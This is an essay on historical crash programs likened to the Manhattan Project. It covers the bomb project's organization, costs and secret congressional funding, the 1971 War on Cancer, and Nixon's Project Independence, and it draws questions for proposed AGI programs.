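# What Past Calls for a New Manhattan Project Delivered, and What That Suggests for AGI

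## How the Manhattan Project was run, and six questions to ask of any copy

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it from 1942 to 1946 at a cost of about $2 billion. At its peak in June 1944, it employed about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand. Its scientists tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Three weeks later, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and then Nagasaki.

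The name has since become shorthand for any national effort to solve a hard technical problem fast. American politicians and scientists have called for "a Manhattan Project" to cure cancer, end oil imports, make fusion power work and, more recently, build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Many also cite the Apollo moon program. They usually mean a crash program, which spends heavily on several approaches at once to reach a goal sooner.

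Calling for "a new Manhattan Project" became a common slogan only after the Cold War. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) searched Google's collection of digitized American books for the phrases "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project". Writers rarely used them during the Cold War, and their frequency began to climb when the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 his news alerts were turning up a new call almost every week, for causes that included thorium reactors, nutritional supplements and protecting the island of Manhattan from rising seas. Because his search covers only two phrases, it would miss a president who compared his program to the splitting of the atom in other words. It is therefore better evidence of when the slogan spread than of when the idea began.

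### From an advisory committee to the Army

The first two years did not look like a crash program. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), a short official history for the Department of Energy, begins with October 11, 1939, when the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Franklin Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein. Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany seemed to be working on them. Roosevelt responded by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Its first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000. Through 1939 and 1940, most of the work took place in university laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it.

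Vannevar Bush changed this. He was a science administrator who persuaded Roosevelt in June 1940 to give scientists a voice inside the executive branch. Bush took over the Uranium Committee, and from mid-1941 he reported directly to the president as head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development. He wanted to know whether uranium could matter in the current war. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences in 1941 disappointed him because the reviewers expected no bomb before 1945 and would promise no immediate applications. In July, he received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists who estimated that about ten kilograms of purified uranium would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in roughly two years.

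Roosevelt approved the project in stages. In October 1941 he told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and at what price, but not to proceed to production. On January 19, 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, he returned Bush's next report with a handwritten "OK" and the advice to keep it in his own safe. In March he told Bush to push the work "with due regard to time". On December 28, 1942, he approved the full-scale plants. In Gosling's judgment, no single decision created the project, and the December approval followed almost inevitably from the earlier ones. Most people who call for a new Manhattan Project imagine a different sequence, in which a president announces a goal and the program begins.

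The Army joined the project in the summer of 1942, when the work had come to need sites, factories and guards, and the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to build. Colonel James Marshall, the Army's first man on the project, set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August, which gave the project its name. He moved cautiously and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On September 17 the Army put Leslie Groves, who had been overseeing construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort. Within two days he had moved to acquire the Tennessee site and won the project a higher priority for scarce materials.

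Groves had overseen more than $8 billion of Army construction between 1940 and 1942, about four times what the bomb would cost, according to Robert Norris's presentation to the National Academies, *Lessons of the Manhattan Project* (2008). Norris thinks the project's secret, if it had one, was the culture of the Army Corps of Engineers and the quality of its officers, who were used to big jobs. Groves kept his Washington staff small and did most of his business by telephone or face to face. Norris also says that Groves did not base decisions on committee reports, which is slightly overstated. Gosling recounts that in November 1942, before the final decisions on which plants to build, Groves sent a review committee under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around the laboratories, and that he had its report when he drafted the recommendations to Roosevelt.

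Groves reported to a Military Policy Committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. A Top Policy Group set broad policy. It consisted of Bush, his deputy James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall. Wellerstein counts fewer than a dozen people with any say over how the country would use the weapon.

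### Two fuels and several ways to make them

A bomb needs material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction, and the scientists had two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so only slow and costly physical methods can separate it. Plutonium is an artificial element. A reactor, which the scientists called a pile, makes it from ordinary uranium, and chemists can then extract it.

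When the section leaders met on May 23, 1942, nobody knew which method would work, so they recommended pursuing four at once: the plutonium pile and three ways of enriching uranium, by centrifuge, by magnets, and by forcing uranium gas through a porous barrier (gaseous diffusion). The term "parallel approaches" means paying for several technical routes to one goal because nobody knows which will succeed. In November the Military Policy Committee dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing in trials, and took the other methods straight to full scale without pilot plants. Groves later added another enrichment method, thermal diffusion. Norris notes that every method the project built contributed to the bombs.

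The stages overlapped as well. On December 1, 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building for plutonium production. This was the day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. DuPont's managers had already warned Groves that they thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low.

Norris openly describes the drawbacks of this kind of haste. At the gaseous diffusion works, Groves ordered the removal of newly installed machines for making the barrier because he had come to prefer another design. He could do that in wartime. But when the Pentagon developed and produced Cold War weapons in the same overlapping way, a practice called "concurrency", congressional committees blamed it for billions of dollars of waste and for defective planes, missiles and tanks.

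### Where the money went, and how far the estimates missed

*The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, from the Brookings think tank's study of American nuclear spending, puts the project's cost through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time.

| Site or item | Spending to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
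| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford took a little over 80 percent of the money and Los Alamos 4 percent. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, concludes from the same figures that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of research. Nearly three-quarters of the money went on plant rather than running costs. He makes the same point about Germany, whose scientists were not so far behind in theory but whose government never came close to an industrial program. Anyone who proposes to gather the best minds in one place and give them what they need is proposing to copy only the part of the project done at Los Alamos.

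The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, five times what its planners had estimated. In his December 1942 report to Roosevelt (copy at the National Security Archive), Bush put the entire program at about $400 million, including operating costs. The Corps of Engineers had already made $85 million of that available from its construction funds. Bush asked for the other $315 million, according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein 2011).

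*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), gives a much larger overrun, from an original estimate of about $148 million to a final $2.2 billion, a factor of nearly fifteen. But the estimate covers 1942 to 1944 and the final figure runs to 1946, so this compares three years of planned spending with five years of actual spending. The $148 million also appears to predate the decision to build everything at full scale, although the CRS gives no breakdown. According to a passage from Groves's memoir, reproduced in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), people in September 1942 expected the whole project to cost less than $100 million.

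Bush's $400 million is the fairer baseline, because he meant it to cover the whole program and Roosevelt had it in front of him when he approved the plants. Gosling gives $500 million for the same approval, which would make the final cost a little over four times the estimate. Even by these more favorable estimates, the Manhattan Project cost four or five times what Bush told Roosevelt it would.

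### How the money got past Congress

A federal program usually needs two laws before it can spend. An authorization permits the program and its spending, often up to a stated sum. An appropriation provides the money, and House and Senate committees write it each year after hearings in which members can ask what the public is getting. A program can have a large authorization and receive very little money. An agency can spend its money through grants, which fund research that a scientist proposes, or through contracts, which buy work that the government has specified. Groves ran a construction enterprise through contracts.

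He never had to defend a budget in the open, and Roosevelt wanted it that way. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces a short note to Bush in which Roosevelt extended the project's authority and required "absolute secrecy". Bush told Roosevelt that going before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein found a further motive in Bush's correspondence. Bush doubted that any such committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. So the early money came from funds the president could spend at his own discretion and from sums Congress had voted to the Corps of Engineers for other purposes.

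By 1944 the project cost more than these sources could cover. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Stimson and Bush went to the leaders of the House, bringing General Marshall to impress them, and then to a few senators. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff. The leaders put $800 million into that year's military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who asked about it.

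CRS describes the same episode, in February 1944, as essentially a "blank check" and writes, citing Groves among others, that the congressional leaders "remained completely in the dark". The leaders themselves cannot have been completely in the dark, because one of them, Senator Elmer Thomas, recalled in his memoir that he was floored to hear of a bomb that a single plane could drop. Only the handful in the room knew about the bomb when several hundred of their colleagues voted for the money.

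Members of Congress who grew curious about the project could not find out about it for a long time. When Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about it, Stimson told him in effect to trust the War Department. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who paid his own way to inspect military sites, could not get into Oak Ridge until after Roosevelt's death.

Wellerstein stresses that Soviet spies penetrated the project deeply despite this secrecy, and he attributes German and Japanese ignorance of it largely to their weak intelligence work inside the United States. The secrecy was most effective at keeping Americans uninformed. It also narrowed thinking about the bomb's purpose. The work began as a deterrent against a German bomb, but it turned out that German scientists had never got beyond exploratory research. The planners carried on, came to assume that the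 United States would use the weapon whether or not its enemy had one, and turned from Germany to Japan. When a group of scientists in Chicago tried to open a discussion of that shift, the people in power did not take the effort seriously.

### What the callers leave out

People who call for a new Manhattan Project seldom want any of this. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?*, they seem to want to round up the experts, give them nearly unlimited resources, let them chase every lead, and expect results in three to five years. In the archives he finds a gamble at very long odds that drew resources away from other wartime needs, had no outside audit, and was run by a small group that kept dissent from reaching anyone who might act on it. Calling publicly for another one is also odd, because the original had no public campaign behind it and Groves's security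 men would have silenced one.

Wellerstein's objection has force even though, as he knows, people who call for "a Manhattan Project" are using a figure of speech and don't mean the censorship. The parts of the project they admire depended on the parts they leave out. Groves could freeze designs before the research was finished and let costs grow fivefold because no committee could stop him. Gosling, who is far friendlier to the project, makes nearly the same point when he calls secrecy a blessing in disguise that let Groves decide things with little regard for normal peacetime politics.

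Still, the objection does not show that a crash program must be secret. Apollo had a public goal, Congress knew what it was funding, and the program put Americans on the moon. But a public program cannot avoid questions the way the Manhattan Project did, so its sponsors need another way to keep the money coming when the estimates turn out wrong. Wellerstein himself is stricter. He would reserve the model for threats on the scale of a Nazi atomic bomb, and even then he would want people to know its faults before they started.

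### Six questions

CRS compared the Manhattan Project with later programs on funding, perceived threat, clarity of the goal and who the customer was. Groves's own list from 1958, which Norris reproduces, is mostly about command. Wellerstein's strongest criticism is about oversight, which neither list covers. The six questions below draw on all three sources.

1. *Is the science ready?* A crash program can speed up engineering, but it cannot schedule a discovery. The question is whether researchers already understand the underlying process well enough that the remaining work is mostly building and testing. For the bomb the answer was yes, with a real gap. Bush's letter to Roosevelt of December 16, 1942, which is also at the National Security Archive (1942), treats controlled atomic power as beyond doubt and a bomb as highly probable, but he warned that nobody could be certain until somebody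 had built one. Norris speaks of theories that were well-founded but largely untested.

2. *Is the goal one definable thing?* People of opposing views should be able to agree on whether the program has reached it. An atomic bomb that explodes is such a goal. The reasons for wanting it shifted during the war, from deterring Germany to defeating Japan, but the object on order stayed the same.

3. *Who will use the product?* The customer is whoever must buy or use the finished technology for the program to count as a success. Here the government was its own customer. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, described the bomb as a weapon that should be decisive in winning the war sooner. It did not have to be cheap, and no private buyer had to prefer it to something else.

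4. *Does the money come and last?* What counts is cash that arrives, year after year, until the work is done. A sum in a speech or an authorization is only a promise of it. The Manhattan Project got everything it asked for and then four or five times the plan, because the country was at war and a few leaders could move the funds unseen. The flow weakened once the war was over, and the American nuclear program languished until the late 1940s.

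5. *Who is in charge?* The test is whether one person can choose between technical routes, sign the contracts and answer for the result. Groves could. His rules of 1958 begin with putting one man in charge, and they go on to give him absolute authority, a small advisory committee and an office outside the White House. He also had an organization under him that had done big construction before.

6. *Who can check them?* Somebody outside the program should be able to see what it is doing, audit the spending and stop it or change its course. For the original, hardly anyone could. Roosevelt and the Top Policy Group had the power, but they were the project's sponsors. Congress as a whole did not know there was anything to audit. Even the counterintelligence officers who watched over the project from the Pentagon answered in practice to Groves, according to a history on the website of the Federation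 of American Scientists.

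## Who was put in charge of the War on Cancer, and whether the science was ready

In his 1971 *State of the Union Address*, President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure for cancer. He said it was time to direct at the disease the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon", and he promised to ask later for any further money researchers could use. Eleven months later he signed the National Cancer Act, which began what Americans came to call the War on Cancer.

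A group of private citizens had been pressing the comparison on Washington for more than a year before he made it, and they also wanted an agency for the effort.

### Mary Lasker's campaign

Mary Lasker was a New York philanthropist whose husband, the advertising executive Albert Lasker, died of cancer in 1952. *Cancer Crusade*, by the political scientist Rettig (1977), describes how she and her friends took control of the American Cancer Society from its physicians in the 1940s and made it pay for research. For the next two decades she worked through friendly committee chairmen in Congress, who raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency that included the National Cancer Institute (NCI). The White House could not restrain the pace of these increases.

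This arrangement broke down in the late 1960s. The chairmen she relied on were gone, and growth in NIH's budget slowed from fiscal year 1968. In his first budget, Nixon requested $181 million for the NCI, 2 percent less than the year before, according to The Cancer Letter's *Cancer History Project book spotlight*.

Lasker found her new approach in a 1968 book by Solomon Garb, a physician who argued that the country should pursue a cure for cancer the way it had pursued spaceflight. Garb thought the space program had shown that money could buy scientific talent, that an agency reporting directly to the president did better than one deep inside a department, and that a clear goal helped a great deal. In December 1969 a committee co-chaired by Garb, which shared an address with Lasker's foundation, ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* telling the president, "MR. NIXON: YOU CAN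 CURE CANCER." It proposed doing so by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The following summer both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution calling the conquest of cancer a national crusade, which its sponsor had also wanted finished by 1976. As Rettig notes, nobody in Congress, the NCI or the Cancer Society publicly called the idea preposterous, and the scientists kept quiet too.

### A panel that wanted its own NASA

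In April 1970 the Senate set up a Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, with 13 scientists and physicians and 13 lay members. Lasker had suggested the panel to Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas, and she helped choose most of its members. With Laurance Rockefeller's help, she recruited several prominent Republican businessmen so that a Republican administration would find the panel hard to dismiss. Its chairman, Benno Schmidt, was the managing partner of a New York investment firm and chaired the board of Memorial Hospital, a leading cancer hospital. Its staff director, Robert Sweek, came from the Atomic Energy Commission, where he had managed a reactor program.

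Schmidt thought the important questions were organizational. By mid-September he had decided that cancer research needed an agency outside NIH. When the panel asked its members a few days later, only five agreed. The basic scientists did not want to break up an organization that had served them well. Over the next three weeks Schmidt lobbied them and Lasker lobbied her friends, and on October 7 the panel accepted his draft. The panel had never consulted the leaders of NIH or of its parent, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

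The panel never fully settled how the new agency should run its research. Sweek wanted experts to write a national plan and carry out most of the work through contracts. The scientists wanted to keep the grant system, in which other scientists judged each proposal. "The staff was hot for a Manhattan Project", one member told Rettig, and the panel "fudged the issue". The scientists got the words "centralized control" struck from the draft. The final text, which Schmidt presented to the Senate in December 1970, recommended both a national plan and generous grants.

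The panel also recommended a National Cancer Authority, independent of NIH, whose legal mission would be "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time". The NCI's budget was to rise from $230 million to $400 million in a single year and to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. To justify the agency, the panel pointed out that the federal government had sometimes given major scientific projects to independent bodies with considerable success. Rettig takes this to mean NASA and the Manhattan Engineer District. The Manhattan District is an odd precedent for independence, since it belonged to the Army. Groves had command of that project, whereas the panel had avoided recommending that anyone have command of cancer research.

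### What researchers knew in 1971

The panel's scientists finished their part of the report in November, nearly two months after the panel had agreed on its main recommendations. Joseph Burchenal, who supervised the editing, recalled that "we mashed it together". Their part listed 103 promising areas for research, including 22 in cancer biology, 23 in immunology and 16 in the study of viruses. A list that long suggests that cancer researchers had plenty to investigate but did not yet know which areas mattered. The scientists who met in May 1942 to plan the atomic bomb, by contrast, were choosing among a handful of ways to make two known materials.

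There were reasonable grounds for optimism, though. Before chemotherapy, half of children with acute leukemia died within four months. By the early 1970s, median survival at many clinics had reached three years, and some children had lived more than five years with no sign of disease. Aggressive radiotherapy could keep 75 percent of patients with early Hodgkin's disease alive for five years. A program that the NCI had run by contract since the 1950s contributed to the success of chemotherapy, so directed research had already had some success in medicine by 1971.

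But these were mostly fast-growing cancers of the blood and lymph system, which account for a small share of cases. The drugs had done far less against slow-growing solid tumors, which were still treated mainly with surgery. The panel's own scientists saw little prospect of better results from cutting out more tissue. Cancer also had nearly a hundred varieties, classified by organ and cell type, which made "the conquest of cancer" a poor choice for a single, definable goal.

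The Senate committee that handled the legislation reported in June 1971 that researchers seemed to agree they were "within striking distance" of a basic understanding of cancer cells. The National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971* reproduces the passage alongside the statute. Even if the researchers were right, they were only close to understanding the disease, whereas physicists already understood the basic science of the bomb when Vannevar Bush asked Roosevelt for the bomb plants in December 1942. The biologist Sol Spiegelman of Columbia University told Time magazine in mid-1971 that trying to cure cancer then might be like trying for the moon "without knowing Newton's laws of motion".

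Congress never seriously examined whether the science was ready. In Rettig's account, NIH director Robert Marston endorsed the panel's claim of great scientific opportunities. Many medical scientists doubted it, but they argued by anecdote, and nobody published a critique of the panel's scientific report. Some of them had hoped that more money for cancer research would lead to more money for other fields too. They put their effort into the fight over the agency.

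Schmidt later said he had known how little science there was to build on. *Mission Possible?*, a retrospective from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the cancer center whose board he had served on, quotes him recalling in 1995 that "we clearly needed fundamental basic research" before anyone could hope for cures. His recollection is partly fair, because the panel did ask for ample basic research in its report, but it is hard to reconcile with the public campaign. One panel member promised "vast inroads" on cancer in a relatively short time, and Yarborough had asked the panel to recommend how to achieve cures for the major forms by 1976.

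### The fight over a separate agency

Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits introduced the panel's plan as a bill in January 1971, three days after Nixon's address. The administration wanted to spend more but leave the structure of NIH unchanged. It feared that a separate agency for cancer would lead to demands for one for heart disease, then for other diseases, until NIH broke up. It also expected a cancer agency to gain its own supporters in Congress, where few members would vote against curing cancer.

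Scientists also objected to Congress removing cancer research from NIH. The understanding of cancer had come from work across biology, much of it by people who were not studying cancer, so scientists argued that a split would harm both cancer research and the rest of NIH. James Shannon, who had directed NIH from 1955 to 1968, said that nobody could balance one field against another after a split. The associations of medical colleges and of experimental biologists took this argument to members of Congress. It was effective, unlike the scientists' objections about the state of the science.

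Lasker's side had the better publicity. In April the advice columnist Ann Landers took up the cause in newspapers across the country, and public pressure on the White House grew. Nixon also had to consider Kennedy a possible opponent in 1972. In May he gave in and offered his own bill, and Kennedy made a deal with the administration. According to The Cancer Letter, the bill kept the number and Republican sponsor of the administration's version, but Kennedy replaced its contents with his own.

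The Senate passed the bill on July 7 by 79 votes to 1. By then, the bill placed the new Conquest of Cancer Agency inside NIH in name, but the agency's director would answer to the president and send him the budget directly, so NIH would not have controlled it. The Cancer Letter describes the Senate's bill as creating an independent agency modeled on NASA, but that description fits Kennedy's original plan rather than the version that passed.

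Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the House health subcommittee, would not accept that. After four weeks of hearings, his subcommittee unanimously approved a bill that kept the NCI as a real part of NIH, and the House passed it on November 15 by 350 votes to 5. The House largely prevailed when the two chambers reconciled their bills. Rogers remembered Kennedy as realistic about it, caring more about getting the research going than about the mechanism. Nixon signed the Act on December 23.

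### What the Act changed

The directors of the NCI and NIH both became presidential appointees. The NCI's director still reported to NIH's director on nearly everything, but now prepared a yearly budget and sent it directly to the president. NIH and its parent department could comment on the budget but not change it.

Congress also created a three-person President's Cancer Panel, which had to meet at least twelve times a year, publish its transcripts and tell the president at once about any delay. The provision came late and almost by accident, when a House Republican was looking for a way to give Nixon his link to the program without taking the NCI out of NIH. Schmidt, who became the panel's first chairman, had fought the provision because he wanted the NCI's director to have that access to the president.

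From that position he ran a good deal of the program. He helped choose the members of the new National Cancer Advisory Board and, acting for them, removed the NCI's director, Carl Baker, by May 1972. A former board member told Rettig in 1974 that "the head of the program is Benno Schmidt", and that Baker's successor, Frank Rauscher, was its executive director. Schmidt was a dominant figure in the War on Cancer, but by law his panel only monitored the work, and he had nothing like Groves's authority over it. The Act also required the NCI to use reviewers from outside government as far as possible in judging research grants, and in practice those scientists decided much of what the money funded.

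The money came, and it lasted. The table sets what Congress appropriated for the NCI, in Rettig's figures, against what it had authorized.

| Fiscal year | Authorized ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Appropriated as share of authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 (before the Act) | – | 233 | – |
| 1972 | 420 | 379 | 90% |
| 1973 | 530 | 492 | 93% |
| 1974 | 640 | 527 | 82% |
| 1975 | 804 | 692 | 86% |
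| 1976 | 899 | 762 | 85% |
| 1977 | 1,074 | 815 | 76% |

The appropriation rose every year and more than tripled in six years, although high inflation offset part of the increase. Congress appropriated about 84 percent of what it had authorized over the period. A further $154 million covered three months in 1976, when the government moved the start of its fiscal year.

Some of this came at the expense of other research, as the critics had predicted. Between 1971 and 1976 the NCI's share of NIH's research budget rose from 20 to 35 percent. Over the same years the budget of the institute that funded most of the basic biology rose from $160 million to $187 million, which was a cut after inflation. The cancer campaigners said they had never wanted this, and Schmidt and Rauscher lobbied for the rest of NIH to grow as well. But the NCI's budget request went directly to the White House, bypassing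 the one level of government that could have weighed cancer against everything else first.

### The Special Virus Cancer Program

One part of the cancer effort did look like an engineering project, and it began before the Act. Scientists had shown that viruses cause some leukemias in chickens, mice and rats. In 1964 the NCI received $10 million to find out whether viruses also cause leukemia in people and, if so, to develop a means of prevention. The institute later added solid tumors and renamed the work the Special Virus Cancer Program. In fiscal year 1971 the program spent $31.2 million on contracts, 40 percent of the NCI's contract spending.

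Carl Baker, then an associate director of the NCI, planned the virus program with Louis Carrese, an industrial sociologist. They adapted a method engineers used to schedule and cost the development of large systems, and called it the "convergence technique". The planners wrote down the program's objectives in detail, listed the possible approaches and chose which to pursue first. They broke these approaches into elements and charted how the elements depended on each other and what staff, equipment and money each would need. They used the chart to choose which research projects to fund. Baker, Carrese and Rauscher, a virologist, worked out the plan in three weeks.

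Baker and Carrese had to leave out the firm time estimates that engineers use for each step of a construction schedule, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Their milestones had an order but no reliable dates. The plan also rested on a guess, as the program's scientists still had only hypotheses about viruses in human cancer when the Panel of Consultants reviewed the field in 1970, six years into the program.

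In March 1973 the National Cancer Advisory Board, responding to complaints from outside scientists, asked a committee under Norman Zinder of Rockefeller University to review the program. The committee reported back a year later. It agreed that viruses were worth studying as a possible cause of human cancer but objected to the goal of a vaccine. The NCI had taken polio as its model, and the committee thought scientists knew far too little about how cancer arises for the comparison to hold.

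The committee was harsher about the management. Program officials dominated the review of contract proposals, and some reviewers held contracts or hoped to get them. Some contracts simply extended the officials' own laboratory work. Most virologists had no way to join the program. The committee was "quite sure" that the same money would have accomplished much more if more laboratories had received it through competition.

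That last claim is a judgment about something that never happened, and it came from the side of university scientists, who stood to gain and had disliked the NCI's contracts from the beginning. The findings about who reviewed whose proposals do not depend on it. Groves also awarded contracts without competition, but he could tell whether a plant was producing uranium. An official buying research into a virus that might not exist has no comparable way to check the results, so it matters much more that the people judging the work are independent of those doing it.

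The NCI accepted most of this. It rebuilt the review groups and brought in outside advisers, and a subcommittee of the board approved the changes in June 1975. Across the institute, the balance between grants and contracts moved from 50–50 to 55–45 between 1972 and 1974. About 250 scientists helped write the national plan that Congress had asked for, which filled seven volumes. The plan was useful for explaining the program to Congress, but hardly anyone used it to run the program from day to day. In 1977 Schmidt told the president that "we are, in truth, profoundly ignorant about the real nature of cancer".

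### Did the War on Cancer succeed?

The campaign did not produce the cures by its own deadline of 1976. People have disputed ever since whether it succeeded in some looser sense, partly because the two usual measures of success can conflict.

Five-year survival is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis, so it can improve without anyone living longer. If doctors find a tumor two years sooner and the patient dies on the same day as before, the recorded survival time grows by two years. Screening also finds some slow tumors that would never have killed the patient, and those patients count as survivors. The death rate, adjusted for the aging of the population, avoids both problems. But anything that prevents cancer lowers it, as does better treatment, so it can fall even if laboratory research contributed nothing.

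John Bailar, a biostatistician, and Elaine Smith measured progress against cancer by the death rate. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1986, they reported that the age-adjusted rate had risen between 1950 and 1982, concluded that the country was losing the war, and called for research to shift from treatment to prevention. Bailar returned to the subject in the same journal in 1997, with Heather Gornik. They found that the rate had begun to fall, by 1 percent between 1991 and 1994, but was still 6 percent higher than in 1970. They credited the decline mostly to less smoking and better screening and called the effect of new treatments largely disappointing.

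Both papers described the figures at the time accurately, but the figures have since changed a great deal. According to the American Cancer Society's statistics for 2026, the cancer death rate fell by 34 percent from its peak in 1991 to 2023. Five-year survival for all cancers together has reached 70 percent, up from 49 percent in the mid-1970s. The Society was part of Lasker's coalition and has always had reason to report progress, but the death rate comes from death certificates and is hard to distort. Starting from the peak makes the fall look larger. Combining the Society's figure with Bailar and Gornik's gives a fall of a little under 30 percent since 1970, though this is approximate because the two sources adjust for age differently.

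It is harder to say how much of this is due to the Act. The Society credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

The Act deserves the least credit for the part of the fall in the cancer death rate that came from people giving up cigarettes. A dramatic rise in lung cancer among men was one reason the rate had climbed before 1971, and that epidemic receded as people stopped smoking. The Panel of Consultants said that smoking caused lung cancer, but the Act does not mention tobacco. The NCI's program on cancer-causing chemicals, the part of its work closest to prevention, got little attention until 1974.

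The Act may have saved some lives by spreading existing methods of early detection. The Pap test for cervical cancer was already in use in 1971, and the problem was getting women to take it regularly. Congress revived a program to spread such methods, and the program's budget rose from $5 million in fiscal year 1973 to $34 million the next year. But survival had been improving since long before the Act. The share of patients who lived five years after treatment rose from less than one in five in 1930 to one in four by the late 1940s and one in three by the late 1950s.

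The Act's strongest case is in treatment, though the benefit there was slow and indirect. Memorial Sloan Kettering points to Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop's discovery, within ten years of the signing, of cancer-causing genes in our own cells, and to the drugs that now turn the immune system against tumors. By its account, metastatic melanoma, once among the deadliest cancers, is now curable in more than half of cases. The center's president at the time, Craig Thompson, says these advances needed tools of cell and molecular biology that the Act's money had paid for. He led an institution that helped write the Act and benefits from cancer funding, and we can't know what would have happened with a smaller budget. Still, the program more than tripled its spending and sustained it, which very probably made some of these advances happen sooner. The scientists who fought Lasker's agency in 1971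 had said that fundamental biology of the kind Thompson describes would have to come first.

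## Setting a date and finding a buyer in Project Independence and synthetic fuels

Less than two years after signing the National Cancer Act, Nixon made the same comparison about energy. In October 1973 Arab oil exporters stopped shipments to the United States over its support for Israel, and the world price of oil jumped. On November 7 Nixon announced Project Independence and asked Americans to pursue it "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project". He said that by 1980 the country would have the potential to meet its energy needs without any foreign source.

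This deadline came from the president, unlike the one for curing cancer, which had come from campaigners. The goal was looser than it sounded, since a country could have the "potential" to do without foreign oil and still import it because it was cheaper. In his *Address by Richard Nixon on the National Energy Policy* (1973), broadcast eighteen days later, Nixon put the goal more strongly, saying Americans would "not have to rely on any source of energy beyond our own". He did not explain how to judge whether the country had met the goal.

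### Speed limits and a pipeline

Many of Nixon's proposals were meant to reduce fuel use. On November 7 he asked people to heat their homes less, drive more slowly and turn off unnecessary lights. He also wanted faster licensing of nuclear plants, more use of coal, temporary relief from some environmental rules, and a law allowing an oil pipeline across Alaska.

In the second address Nixon cut the gasoline that refiners could send to wholesalers by 15 percent, so that they would make more heating oil, and he asked filling stations to close from Saturday night to Sunday night. Airlines were to get less jet fuel and homes 15 percent less heating oil. Once Congress gave him the power, he would ban ornamental outdoor lighting and set a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour for cars. None of the steps he announced that evening would have produced new energy. Nixon expected the speed limit to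 save 200,000 barrels of gasoline a day, equal to about 3 percent of the roughly 6 million barrels of oil the country was then importing daily.

The Alaska pipeline did add to supply. Nixon signed the law for it on November 16. Companies had found the oil in 1968, they knew how to build a pipeline, and refiners were waiting to buy the oil. A series of lawsuits had held them up, so Congress sharply limited further court challenges. Oil began to flow in 1977. But the companies had planned the pipeline years before Nixon announced Project Independence, and the bill for it was already well advanced in Congress by then.

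### Price controls

Meanwhile the government was holding down the price of American oil. Nixon had imposed general price controls in 1971, and the controls on oil outlasted the rest. They worked against his goal. Producers who had to sell below the world price had less reason to drill, and drivers had less reason to save fuel because they paid a blend of the cheap domestic price and the high foreign one. From late 1974, refiners with plenty of cheap domestic oil also had to make payments to refiners who depended on imports, which amounted to a subsidy on each imported barrel.

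The government also controlled where oil could go. According to *In the Spirit of Apollo, with the Determination of the Manhattan Project*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, companies needed federal permission to move supplies between regions, so some areas ran short while others had a surplus. The post blames these rules and the price controls, more than the embargo, for turning a rise in the world oil price into an American energy crisis.

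The annual figures partly support this. Net imports (imports minus exports) averaged 6.0 million barrels a day in 1973 and 5.9 million in 1974. But the embargo lasted only from October to March, so yearly averages could hide a drop in imports that winter. The controls lasted far longer, until President Ronald Reagan ended them in 1981, after the target date had passed.

### A new agency every year or two

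Nixon put an Energy Emergency Action Group under his chief energy adviser, John Love, who resigned in early December. The following year Congress created a Federal Energy Administration to handle prices and supplies. In November 1974 the agency published its Project Independence report, which looked mainly at what the country could do by 1985. The results depended heavily on the world oil price, because expensive foreign oil would make it worthwhile to drill at home and save fuel. Two months later, a little over a year after the original deadline was set, President Gerald Ford replaced it with 1985 and aimed only to keep a cutoff from crippling the country.

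In 1974 Congress set up a separate agency for research, the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over work on everything from coal to fusion. The Congressional Research Service notes that it absorbed the Atomic Energy Commission, and with it the plants that Groves had built. But it lacked Groves's authority, since another agency set the price of oil and private companies produced nearly all of it.

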